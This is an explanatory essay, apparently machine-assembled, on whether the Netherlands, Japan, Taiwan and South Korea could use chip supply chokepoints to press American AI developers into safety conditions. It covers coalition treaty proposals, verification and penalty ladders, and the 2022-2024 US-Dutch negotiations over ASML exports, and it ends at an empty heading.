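# Whether allied chip suppliers could make American AI developers accept safety conditions

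## Who supplies what to American AI developers, and what a safety condition would be

American companies train most of the world's leading AI models. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026) counts 40 such models from the United States by 2025, against 15 from China and three from Europe. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are known as frontier developers. They depend on specialised chips that no American company makes from start to finish. A Dutch firm builds the machines that print the finest circuits, Japanese firms supply much of the material, a Taiwanese firm does most of the manufacturing, and two South Korean firms make most of the memory.

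Several of these stages are chokepoints, run by one or a few suppliers that buyers could not replace for years. The governments of the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea hold these chokepoints because they have jurisdiction over the suppliers. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues that control over such chokepoints may give states power that does not come directly from military superiority. All four countries are middle powers, with real economic or technical weight but far less than the United States or China, and they rely on the United States for their defence.

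A safety condition is a requirement that American developers accept commitments on safety in order to keep receiving supplies from allied countries. A supply cut is the refusal or delay of exports that would enforce that requirement. How well either would work depends first on what each country sells and to whom.

### From a Dutch machine to an American data centre

An AI chip begins as a blank disc of silicon, called a wafer, coated with photoresist, a chemical that hardens or softens where light hits it. A lithography machine projects light through a patterned mask onto the wafer. The factory washes away the soft parts, etches the silicon underneath and repeats the cycle layer after layer. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* distinguishes two kinds of lithography machine. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use 193-nanometre light and can make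 chips down to the generation the industry calls 7 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and are used for the 5-nanometre generation and everything finer, including the leading AI chips.

ASML, in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, makes every EUV machine in the world. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up on EUV. Sim and colleagues put the starting price at roughly $220 million a machine, which reflects how hard the machines are to build. A laser has to hit droplets of tin 50,000 times a second to produce the light. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the beam has to travel through a vacuum, guided by mirrors that only the German firm Zeiss can make.

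Published figures for ASML's yearly output differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. Sim and colleagues write that ASML sells around 40 of its most advanced systems a year; Dylan writes that it produces around 70. ASML's *Financial performance*, a chapter of its annual report for 2025, reports sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025 and 44 in 2024, counting each machine in the year the company booked its revenue. The 2025 sales comprised 44 standard "low-NA" machines and four of the newer "High-NA" type, whose optics gather light from a wider angle and so print finer detail. Sim and colleagues' estimate is close to the 2024 total. Dylan's probably describes capacity for 2026, since ASML (2026) put that at around 65 low-NA machines, plus the High-NA machines. Larger totals in the company's press releases, such as the 327 lithography systems it sold in 2025, consist mostly of DUV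 machines.

ASML's output is rising quickly but still falls short of demand. In July 2026 the company planned to add 30% to its low-NA capacity in 2027, bringing it to about 85 machines, and was studying another 30% for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. By October it expected planned supply in both years to be less than customers want, and some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and even 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). ASML also sells upgrades that let machines already in the field process more wafers, so counting only new machines understates how much it adds to the world's chipmaking capacity. It also sends engineers to work alongside its machines, and much of their skill comes only with experience.

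Japan's contribution is spread over many companies. Shin-Etsu and Sumco are the two largest makers of silicon wafers. A few Japanese firms, including JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, make most of the photoresist for EUV, and Hoya and AGC make the blank plates that become EUV masks. Tokyo Electron builds nearly all the machines that coat wafers with resist before EUV exposure and develop the resist afterwards. Ajinomoto, a food company, makes the insulating film inside the base that most high-end processors sit on.

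TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, uses the machines and materials to make AI processors for Nvidia and AMD, as well as those that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Samsung and Intel offer the same service, but on a much smaller scale for the most advanced chips. ASML describes contract manufacturing as a market led by a single major company. Most of TSMC's advanced production is still in Taiwan, although the company is building factories in Arizona.

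These processors need fast memory beside them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks memory chips on top of one another so that data can reach the processor through thousands of connections at once. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. SK Hynix had more than half the market in 2025. Estimates of market share, both for HBM and for TSMC's stage of production, vary with how analysts define the market, and the ranking of the firms is more certain than any percentage. Micron is a domestic supplier for American buyers, who have none for EUV machines. But it could not replace both Korean firms at their present volumes, and it makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

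Most of the memory then goes to Taiwan, where TSMC mounts the stacks and the processor side by side on a slice of silicon that wires them together. This step, advanced packaging, has been a bottleneck in the AI boom. Server makers, many of them Taiwanese companies with plants in Mexico and the United States, build the packaged chips into racks. The buyers are usually hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. Google trains models on its own machines, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so the company that trains a model is often not the one that bought the chips.

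| Stage | Main suppliers | Holder | Immediate customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands | TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel, Micron |
| Wafers, photoresist, mask blanks, coating machines | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Hoya, Tokyo Electron | Japan | The same chipmakers, and mask makers |
| AI processors and advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom |
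| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea | The same chip designers |

### How directly each government can reach a developer

Google is the only frontier developer in or near the right-hand column of that table, and even Google works through a chip designer, Broadcom, for much of its own hardware. Every holder would have to act on a developer through at least one other company, and the number of companies in between varies.

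It also matters whether a government has jurisdiction over a supplier's headquarters, its production, or both. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) counts the two separately, and the counts can differ widely. It links Swiss-headquartered companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but production in Switzerland to only one. Vietnam has one position through headquarters and four through production. Liu and Turobov point out that neither kind of link establishes government control by itself. Taiwan has both kinds of link to TSMC. The Netherlands has ASML's headquarters and main factory, though ASML's machines contain American components and depend partly on American licences. Japan and Taiwan have Micron factories but not its headquarters.

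Taiwan has the most direct way to target a particular American developer. Each shipment of finished AI processors leaves the island with a buyer and a destination, and an export licence could in principle require the exporter to declare the final user. Taipei could then hold back shipments meant for one hyperscaler and allow the rest. But the final user may be hard to identify, because the paperwork may name a server plant in Mexico, and the server maker may not yet know which data centre, let alone which developer, will get the racks.

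South Korea is a step further back in the supply chain. The customer for its HBM is often American, but the memory usually goes first to a packaging line in Taiwan. Once the memory is inside a standard Nvidia product, Nvidia can sell that product to any of its customers. The South Korean government could refuse to supply Nvidia at all, or could demand a promise from Nvidia about where the finished chips end up. Google and Amazon would be easier to single out, since memory for a chip that Google designed will end up in a machine that Google controls.

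The Dutch and the Japanese sell mainly to chipmakers, and mainly in Asia. ASML attributes €28.1 billion of its €32.7 billion in 2025 sales to Asia and €4.1 billion to the United States. China took 33% of the company's system sales in 2025, as TrendForce reported from ASML's presentation, but those sales are irrelevant here because export controls have kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. The Asian EUV customers that matter are in Taiwan and South Korea. South Korea was ASML's largest customer country in the first quarter of 2026, according to Heise's *Lithography systems*, so a Dutch supply cut would affect memory as well as processors. ASML's American sales are a more direct link to American AI developers, but they go to chip factories in the United States rather than to the developers themselves.

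An EUV machine in a TSMC factory may print wafers for Apple one week and for Nvidia the next. If the Dutch government withheld the machine, TSMC would have less capacity for all its customers, including those with no connection to AI. To target one developer, the government would have to attach an end-use term to the export licence, allowing TSMC to have the machine only if it agreed not to make chips that would reach a developer in breach of the safety condition. TSMC would then need a matching promise from Nvidia, Nvidia would need one from the server makers and hyperscalers, and the hyperscalers would need one from their cloud customers. Japan would need the same chain of promises to target a developer through its photoresist exports.

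End-use terms on lithography machines exist. An American rule of October 2023, which Dylan describes, required licences for some of ASML's older DUV machines only if the buyer meant to use them for advanced chips. That term covered what happened in the buyer's own factory, where an inspector could look. A safety condition would cover the conduct of a company four or five contracts away. TSMC or Samsung would have to enforce it at the first link, but each answers to another government and earns much of its money from the customers it would have to police. So the Dutch and the Japanese could threaten the whole American AI industry on their own, but they would need help from Taiwan or South Korea to single out one company.

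The United States can control foreign firms' sales in this way through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software. Because American design software and components are used throughout the chip industry, the Commerce Department can require a licence even for a shipment between two foreign countries. Two versions of the rule, from December 2024, cover the re-export of ASML's machines from third countries. The rule can forbid a sale but cannot oblige ASML or TSMC to make one, so it offers no direct remedy against a supply cut. It would matter in such a dispute because Washington could use it to block other sales in return.

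### The four parts of a safety condition

To work as a condition of supply, a safety demand has to specify the commitment, who is bound by it, how compliance will be checked, and the penalty for breaking it. A vague demand, such as that developers be careful, gives an export-licensing officer nothing to act on.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It has all four elements, although states would bind themselves rather than suppliers binding their customers. The commitment is a ban on training that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, with approval and monitoring required between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The parties are governments, which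 would impose the limit on companies at home. Governments would check compliance by locating existing chips, tracking new ones and giving inspectors physical access to data centres, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. The penalties range from sanctions and visa bans to export controls on chips and the inputs for making them, which is the instrument the four holders have. The executive council that runs the treaty could also admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist. They also assume that Washington wants the agreement, whereas a safety condition is for the case where Washington is indifferent or opposed.

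A much smaller demand would be outside testing before a model's release. The commitment might be that no frontier developer will release a model above a certain size until independent testers have had it for, say, 30 days and have reported on whether it can help with things like biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. The drafters would have to decide whether the model must pass the tests or only undergo them. Requiring only testing is easier to write, but it lets a company release a model with alarming results. If the model must pass, somebody has to set the passing standard, which gives them a veto over an American product. The drafters would also have to say whether use inside the company counts as release, since a developer can use a model for its own research long before the public sees it.

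The developer is the obvious party to bind to the commitment, because it alone controls the model and the release date. But if it rents its computing, it has no order at TSMC for anyone to delay. The holders could instead bind the hyperscaler, which buys the hardware and could write the testing duty into its rental contracts, but it would then risk losing chips over a tenant's behaviour. Or they could ask the US government to require testing by law. That would cover every developer at once, but the holders would then be making a demand on a sovereign ally rather than setting a term of trade. This example assumes that the developer signs the commitment and that its hyperscaler separately undertakes not to give it newly delivered chips while the developer is in breach.

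It is fairly easy to check that testers had the model for 30 days before its release, because the release is public and the testers know when they received the model. It is harder to check that the model on sale is the one they tested, because the developer can train it further or remove a safeguard afterwards. The developer could submit a digital fingerprint of the tested version, but this is useful only if an inspector can compare it with the model running in the data centre. The holders would also need testers whom both they and the developer trust with an unreleased model.

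As a penalty, Taiwan might hold the next shipments of processors for the data centres that serve the developer, and release them once the testers have finished their work. This cut would have a specific target and a clear end point, and the developer could easily lift it by allowing the tests. Like any supply cut, it would affect future chips but leave the installed ones running. A developer determined to release an untested model could therefore do so on the hardware it already had, but would have less computing power for its next model.

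### Threats and offers, safety and access

The condition described so far relies on a threat. The holders could also offer more chips, or faster delivery, to developers that accept outside testing or to the hyperscalers behind those developers. The chip shortage would make this offer valuable. If ASML raises its capacity from about 65 low-NA machines to about 85, a government that could influence where the 20 extra machines go, and which customers get the chips they print, could offer those chips in return for accepting testing.

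A threat to cut supply and an offer of extra supply have different consequences if the other side refuses. After a refused threat, the government that made it must either stop exports, at great cost to its own firms, or back down in public. After a refused offer, the extra supply can be sold to the next customer in the queue, and the government has lost very little. Unlike a threat, however, an offer requires spare or new output to promise and a government that can influence the order in which a private company serves its customers, which is different from refusing an export licence. The distinction is less clear when supply is short, because giving extra chips to developers that sign leaves fewer for those that refuse. The buyer's existing contracts can help distinguish the two. Withholding what a supplier has already agreed to deliver is a supply cut, while allocating new output by preference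 is an offer.

Holders of a chokepoint must separately choose what to ask for, and much writing on the subject fails to distinguish demands for safety from demands for access. Dylan's definition of "sovereign AI", the goal that leads many middle powers to look for chokepoints, includes both making advanced AI conform to a state's norms, laws and values and creating economic value at home. The first aim can lead to a demand for safety. The second leads more naturally to a demand for access, meaning a guarantee that a country's companies and public services can use the best American models, or a share of the computing power that runs them.

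Washington or a developer can grant one country access to American models and refuse it to another, so each supplier country can bargain for access alone and keep what it gets. Outside testing protects people in every country, including those whose governments risked nothing to obtain it. Each supplier country therefore has a reason to let the others take the risk of demanding a safety condition, and a reason to drop the condition if Washington separately offers it access. Pre-release testing provides both shared protection and some early access, because the testers must have the model before anyone else does. A government that runs the tests itself learns early what the next American model can do, and the developer may suspect that the government demanded testing for that reason.

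## The case that a coalition could impose safety conditions

Each supplier country has less reason to let the others take the risk if a treaty obliges all of them to act at the same time. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), a paper by Alfour and colleagues from two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, proposes such a treaty. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far outperforms people at every kind of mental work. That is a much larger demand than outside testing before release, but both raise the problem of how countries without frontier developers could force terms on the country that has them. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, rejects the plan as unworkable but calls it perhaps the only public attempt to explain what success would take.

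### The Vassal's Wager

The case starts from what may happen to allies that do nothing. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), a companion paper, considers a world in which AI has taken over most of the work of AI research. The best system produces the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage keeps growing until it can overpower everyone else. Without an international agreement, the authors expect the superpowers to race, with three possible endings: one superpower dominates the world permanently, people lose control of the AI, or a superpower that sees itself losing attacks its rival's programme and starts a major war.

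A middle power has little chance of winning such a race. It can ally itself with one of the superpowers and hope for the best, a strategy that *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a war with its rival along the way, and then chooses to respect its ally's sovereignty. If, for illustration, each step had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the wager would succeed about 24% of the time. Even then, the paper points out, the ally would have no recourse against anything its patron later decided to do.

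The four holders are arguably making this wager already. Their dependence on American protection is usually a reason for caution, but under the paper's argument it becomes a reason to act. If the alliance will not protect a country from the worst results of the race, straining it is less risky than it seems. A government could also try to get better terms from its patron, as the research organisation Forethought recommends in its advice on securing access to frontier AI.

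This argument depends heavily on the assumption that AI will automate AI research. If progress levels off before that point, the authors think the future is much harder to predict. They still expect middle powers to lose diplomatic influence as companies based in the superpowers automate their economies. But an American defence guarantee would then keep much of its value, and a government that had damaged it would have lost more than it gained.

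The companion paper is fairly pessimistic about chokepoints used alone. It says Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI programmes by withholding supplies, but that the superpowers would probably build domestic supply chains in "a handful of years". It also expresses doubt that nuclear-armed middle powers could deter the race, because the red lines for a nuclear threat are unclear and there is no small first step. It favours pressure that goes beyond chips and can increase gradually.

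### How the agreement would work

Members of the proposed agreement would accept a system for verifying that nobody is building superintelligence. Alfour and colleagues suggest taking this system from Articles IV to IX of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Those articles contain the draft's training limits, chip monitoring and research restrictions, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Alfour and colleagues add a way to press other countries to join before any superpower has agreed.

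Members would first apply pressure through trade, with comprehensive export controls on AI hardware and software and restrictions on imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement. The export controls would cut developers' supplies, while the import restrictions would reduce their income and give a role to countries that have many AI customers but no chip industry. The proposal's precedents are the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bars members from trading certain listed chemicals with non-members, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the United States backed both treaties, whereas here it would be one of the main targets.

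The agreement would then set red lines for AI research outside the verification system and attach a penalty to each. Penalties would start with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to full economic isolation. Under the proposal, the most dangerous research would count as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and members could claim a right of self-defence against it.

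Fixing the penalties in advance lets Washington know what penalty its next step would bring. It also helps each member government resist American pressure, since it can tell American negotiators that the treaty leaves it no choice. A testing condition could use a similar but shorter schedule of penalties. If a developer released an untested model, Taiwan might first hold one shipment of processors for the data centres that run the model. A second release could stop all new processors for the hyperscaler that operates those data centres, and a third could also stop shipments of Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory.

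On that ladder, Taiwan alone would risk American retaliation at the first step. Alfour and colleagues therefore want every member to escalate together, so that any retaliation falls on the whole coalition. In a joint first step, South Korea might delay memory shipments for the same hyperscaler's chips while members without chip firms suspended the developer's services in their own markets. Washington would then have more countries to retaliate against, but it could still single out one.

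### The 20% thresholds and the snowball

The agreement would take effect once its signatories represented at least 20% of world GDP and at least 20% of world population. Until then, a country could sign without imposing anything on anyone. The delay is intended to let governments learn how many others were willing to act before they antagonised a superpower, and to spare them large sacrifices while the coalition was too small to have leverage. The threshold is meant to be high enough to put real pressure on a superpower but reachable without one.

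The four chokepoint holders fall far below the threshold. Together they have about 7% of world GDP at market exchange rates and less than 3% of the world's population. Adding the rest of the European Union, Britain, Canada and Australia would raise their share of GDP to around 30%, but their share of population would still be under 10%. Meeting the population threshold would therefore require either India, which has nearly 18% of the world's people, or several other large developing countries.

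Meeting the thresholds also wouldn't ensure that the coalition could cut off chip supplies. India, Brazil, Canada and the five largest economies of western Europe could meet both without any of the four holders. The coalition could then close a large market but withhold few of the key chip supplies. Naming the holders as required members could fix this. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a similar rule, and it has never entered into force because some of the 44 states that must all ratify it have not.

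According to the proposal, membership should grow by itself once the agreement is active. Each new member enlarges the market and the range of supplies closed to outsiders, which gives the next country a stronger reason to join. Eventually the superpowers face the same choice. If one joined, the other would have to race against both its main rival and most of the world economy, which, according to the proposal, could lead both to cooperate instead of racing. The superpower that is behind would presumably join first, because a halt would stop a race it was losing.

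The later stages of this process are more plausible than the first. The United States has about a quarter of world GDP, which is more than the coalition would need to start. An undecided country would therefore be weighing the coalition's market and hardware against a larger American market and the leading AI services. It also could not rely on the coalition for complete AI processors, because American companies design most of them. Early members would have to join mainly because they believed in the agreement's purpose, and the commercial advantages would come later.

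### A coalition that holds the chips but not everyone

MIRI argues in *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (2025) that a treaty can work without universal membership if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Outsiders could not buy new AI chips or the machines to make them, and their existing chips would wear out and become outdated. Members would monitor their own data centres, so outsiders could not get round the ban by renting computing power there. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies to fund, host or teach banned research anywhere.

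MIRI combines these restrictions with rewards. A country that joins could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and poorer members would get help paying for monitoring. A country that leaves would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own chip clusters, and would still face action if it raced for superintelligence. MIRI expects the combination to make racing alone "a visible, difficult, losing bet".

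This argument only partly supports an allied coalition against Washington, because the United States and China lead MIRI's own draft treaty. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the project to the defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands as important partners and calls it vital that the countries with very large stocks of advanced chips join.

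Several of MIRI's steps fail if the United States is outside the coalition. Most AI chips are in American data centres, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). American companies also run much of the cloud computing that other countries rent, and employ many of the researchers whom the rules on assistance are meant to restrain. The coalition would still control new lithography machines, new processors and much of the new memory, but not the chips already installed in the United States.

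Barnett, who also works at MIRI, thinks restraint could be harder to arrange if states were less clearly aligned with the US or China. On this view, a US–China agreement is plausible today because each power could bring its allies along. But the coalition that Alfour and colleagues describe needs allies that will act independently of Washington. Obedient allies would help an agreement succeed if Washington wanted one, but their obedience would rule out the coalition if Washington refused.

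Other proposals to use chips as an incentive for regulation also tend to include the United States. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose non-members would lose access to the most advanced AI chips. Members would harmonise their standards for frontier AI, so this comes close to a safety condition. But the plan builds on the leverage that allied states now hold jointly, and the wider scheme includes an American-led AI partnership. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, likewise asks the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then build the international agreement. Miotti runs ControlAI, one of the two organisations behind the middle-power paper, and concedes that Washington has minimal interest in international cooperation.

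### Pressure on one member at a time

Soon after the middle-power proposal appeared online, a reader raised what may be its most serious practical problem. The plan depends on members absorbing retaliation together, but the United States can press them separately and make leaving early attractive to any one of them. An author replied that this was a good point that there had not been time to address in the first version, and suggested "very heavy penalties for defecting" as a possible remedy.

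The supply chain would give members some ways to impose such penalties. Suppose the United States offered the Netherlands tariff relief if ASML resumed its deliveries. Germany, if it were a member, could stop Zeiss from supplying the mirrors that every EUV machine needs. If South Korea made a separate deal, its chipmakers would still depend on Japanese photoresist and Dutch machines. Few of these firms can produce much without the others, so a coalition that included most of the chain could hurt a member that left.

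Penalties heavy enough to outweigh whatever Washington offered or threatened could also make governments reluctant to sign. Leicht objects that the plan has no off-ramps and greatly rewards defection, and harsher exit terms would worsen the first problem. The author's reply relied less on penalties than on leaders' convictions. Leaders who expected the United States to dismantle their state even in the best outcome of the race would be hard to tempt with a trade deal. How long a coalition could resist separate offers therefore depends largely on what its leaders believe about AI.

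### Belief, timing and losses

The belief has to be quite specific. A government that thinks only that AI will be immensely powerful may decide to back the likely winner, as in the Vassal's Wager. In *The Three Filters*, Amadori, who works at ControlAI, expects superpowers that grasp the potential of superintelligence to race for it unless strong international coordination stops them. Amadori therefore wants mass awareness of the dangers as well as coordination. Fear of losing sovereignty may not be enough either. Another reader of the proposal noted that governments with that fear might prefer to build their own weapons, since a coalition with security commitments also takes away some sovereignty.

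Some evidence suggests that concern is spreading among legislators. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* describes briefings for more than 200 parliamentarians and a group of over 110 British lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. By June 2026 Miotti counted more than 150 in Britain and Canada. This is quick growth for a young campaign, but neither country is one of the four holders, and ControlAI's plan to expand into the rest of the G7 would reach only one of them, Japan. A legislator's signature on a statement is also a much smaller step than a cabinet's decision to stop exports.

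The coalition would also have to form early. Alfour and colleagues think diplomatic and economic pressure could be enough if it came soon, but that even complete economic isolation might fail once a superpower believed superintelligence was within reach. One reader suggested that leaders would reach that point when they thought superintelligence was two to five years away. An author replied that the concern was reasonable, but that severe economic measures could still slow the superpowers' programmes and buy time. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research run from 2028 to 2033. Leaders who shared the earlier forecasts and expected superintelligence to follow quickly would already be in the two-to-five-year range, where economic pressure may not work.

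Control over chips also becomes less useful as training methods improve. Barnett gives estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. At the low end, a training run that needs 27,000 chips today would need about 1,000 in three years. At the high end, a single chip would be more than enough. Barnett adds that there may be no reliable warning before restraint becomes impossible, and recommends acting before the danger is clear. The need to act that early makes the first two requirements hard to meet together, since most governments would want to see clear danger before risking their alliance with the United States.

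Finally, members would have to tolerate large losses from forgone sales and retaliation. Leicht calls using chip leverage "economically suicidal", but thinks middle powers might do it anyway if the next few years go badly enough for them. Demanding only 30 days of outside testing would reduce the losses, because an American developer could comply without giving up its business and Washington would have less reason to fight the demand. But the coalition would also gain less, which would make the remaining losses harder to justify. Alfour and colleagues can defend severe economic pain as necessary to prevent human extinction, while a Dutch or Taiwanese government would have to persuade voters to accept losses for a month of testing.

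## The case that the leverage is too weak

The coalition plan would work only if its members could hurt the American AI industry badly enough, and withstand enough retaliation, to make Washington give way. Sceptics doubt this even for ASML, which has the strongest monopoly in the chip supply chain. Their main evidence is a negotiation between the United States and the Netherlands from 2022 to 2024 over ASML's sales to China. Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied it as a "most likely" case, meaning one where leverage had the best chance of working. If control of ASML gave the Dutch little influence over Washington, governments with weaker chokepoints should expect even less.

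### Structural power and escalation dominance

Dylan explains the result with the political economist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, which she defined in *States and Markets* (1988) as the power to shape the frameworks within which states deal with each other, with people and with companies. A state with this power seldom needs to threaten others, because they already work under its rules. One form of it is control over production, which means deciding what gets made, by whom, by what means and for what reward. Strange thought control over production tends to go with information-rich work, because that work determines what factories further down the chain can make.

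Much of the design and software work in the chip industry is American, including the design of the leading AI processors and most of the software behind the chips inside ASML's machines. This is why the US foreign direct product rule reaches so far. The Dutch government can refuse a licence for an ASML machine, but it has no comparable way to control what American companies sell to the rest of the world.

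Structural power gives the United States escalation dominance, the ability to answer each step in a dispute with a more damaging one that the other side cannot match. Suppose the Dutch government held back EUV machines from TSMC until an American developer accepted outside testing. Washington could use the foreign direct product rule to block ASML's sales of older machines to China. If the Dutch then recalled the ASML engineers who maintain EUV machines in American factories, Washington could cut off ASML's supply of American parts. It could also extend the dispute beyond the chip trade into finance or defence, where the Netherlands has few ways to retaliate. Dylan thinks a halt to EUV deliveries would be mutually assured destruction at best, since the Dutch could seriously hurt the United States only by sacrificing ASML's business.

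### ASML's American parts

ASML's dependence on the United States goes back to the origins of EUV. In 1996 Congress cut the Department of Energy's funding for EUV research, and Intel set up a consortium to continue the work. ASML and Zeiss started a European consortium in 1998, and the two consortia merged a year later. Intel supported the merger because it wanted a wider choice of future suppliers. Tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. ASML received a licence to make EUV machines, and two years later it bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, which also had a licence. That left ASML as the only lithography company with access to the American patents.

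ASML still does some of its most important work in the United States. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the EUV light source in San Diego, using lasers from the German firm Trumpf. Each source has more than 450,000 components, and nobody else can make one. Another subsidiary, in San Jose, develops the electron-beam tools that detect defects too small for other instruments. The former Silicon Valley Group site in Wilton, Connecticut, is ASML's largest research base outside Europe.

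Some of these dependencies would be more useful to Washington than others. Cutting off the light sources would end EUV production, but if the Dutch were already withholding the machines, it would not help American developers get chips. It would mainly make the Dutch fear for ASML's survival. Blocking ASML's sales to China would do American developers very little harm, so Washington could do it early and keep it up. China's share of ASML's sales is falling, but the company still expects it to be around 20% in 2026 (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The Department of Energy licence probably matters less than it once did, because American patents generally last 20 years from filing and those from the 1990s should have expired.

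### The negotiations of 2022 to 2024

Washington had already obtained one large concession from the Dutch. In 2019, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House, the Netherlands withdrew ASML's licence to export EUV machines to China (Casteels 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). ASML could still sell its DUV immersion machines there.

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and encouraged its allies to adopt equivalent controls. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, replied in November that the United States could not simply impose such controls, because the Americans needed the Dutch too.

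President Biden raised the DUV machines with Rutte at the White House in January 2023. Later that month his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reached an unpublished deal with the Dutch to limit exports of the machines.

The Dutch controls followed in June 2023. They required a licence for DUV immersion machines that could align a new layer of circuitry with the layer below to within 1.50 nanometres. This covered ASML's most advanced DUV models, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. But in September the Dutch government issued licences that let ASML continue shipping until January 2024. Sales to China surged. Dylan cites reports of 21 DUV machines shipped in October and 16 in November.

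The United States extended its own controls to ASML's less precise machines in October 2023. American export rules normally cover a foreign product only if American content makes up more than a set share of its value. The new rule reduced that share to zero for DUV machines with an alignment error between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres, if the buyer wanted them for advanced chips. ASML's 1970i and 1980i models, which the Dutch rule did not cover, now needed an American licence for that use. In January 2024 the Dutch government revoked the licences it had issued in September for the 2050i and 2100i.

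In September 2024 the Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines, and the American rule no longer applied to them. ABC News' *The Dutch government is expanding export restrictions for processor chip machines* reports that the government cited security risks. Techzine's *Dutch government 'harmonizes' ASML restrictions with US* describes the outcome as the same rules under a different regulator, and adds that earlier Dutch departures from American policy had affected only maintenance and repairs in China. After Washington issued more controls in December 2024, further Dutch controls took effect the following April so that ASML would apply for licences in The Hague instead of Washington, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*. The Dutch kept the right to run the licensing system, but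 largely by adopting the American restrictions.

### What the officials said

Dylan interviewed senior former officials from both governments who had taken part in these negotiations. The interviews covered whether the Netherlands would have imposed its controls on the same timeline without American pressure, where Dutch leverage came from, and why the United States waited to use the foreign direct product rule.

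The answers supported the conclusion that the Dutch would not have acted when they did without American pressure. One former US official said the Netherlands acted "because the United States was forcing them to". ASML's sales and spending also support this conclusion. China bought 70% of the DUV immersion machines that ASML sold in 2024, and ASML spent €16 billion that year on suppliers, most of them in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. Dutch policy towards China was hardening during these years, but it focused on reducing dependence on Chinese imports rather than restricting exports.

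The answers about American restraint most weaken the case for Dutch leverage. No former US official named the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason for restraint. They described the foreign direct product rule as easy to impose, and one called it a "pistol on the table". Some had worried that using it would lead allies to design American components out of their products, but the main reason for waiting was the Biden administration's commitment to its alliances. Sullivan has said publicly that the administration's approach was to work with allies rather than coerce them. Several of the former officials thought in hindsight that Washington should have moved faster or pushed harder.

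This evidence is useful because it comes from people who took part in the decisions, but it has limits. Dylan researched the post for a few weeks as a preview of a longer paper, and does not give the number of interviewees. The interviewees were also recalling events after leaving office, when American officials had little reason to admit that a small ally had worried them. Dylan's chart of reasons for holding back counts those that came up at least once in the transcripts. An official who never mentioned retaliation may have considered it too unlikely to bring up, without believing that it would have done little harm.

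The case also differs from a safety condition in what Washington wanted. It wanted ASML to stop selling certain machines to China, which American law can bring about. If ASML cut off supplies to enforce a safety condition, Washington would want it to resume sales, and could make it do so only through retaliation. The Dutch would therefore start from a somewhat stronger position than in 2023, although they would still be exposed to Washington's other forms of pressure.

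The stakes for the Dutch were also mostly commercial, and Dylan reports no threat from them to withhold EUV machines. The interviews therefore show that owning a chokepoint did not by itself deter Washington, but not how Washington would have reacted to an explicit threat from a government that believed its survival was at stake, as the coalition's supporters expect its members to believe. One former official doubted that the Dutch would ever make such a threat, because it would require more tolerance for risk than they had shown.

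The study covers one country and one American administration. Taiwan can target American buyers more directly than the Netherlands can, but it depends more on the United States for its defence. The Dutch probably looked stronger than they were because the Biden administration valued alliances. A less patient administration could have used the rule at the start.

### Signs of Dutch influence

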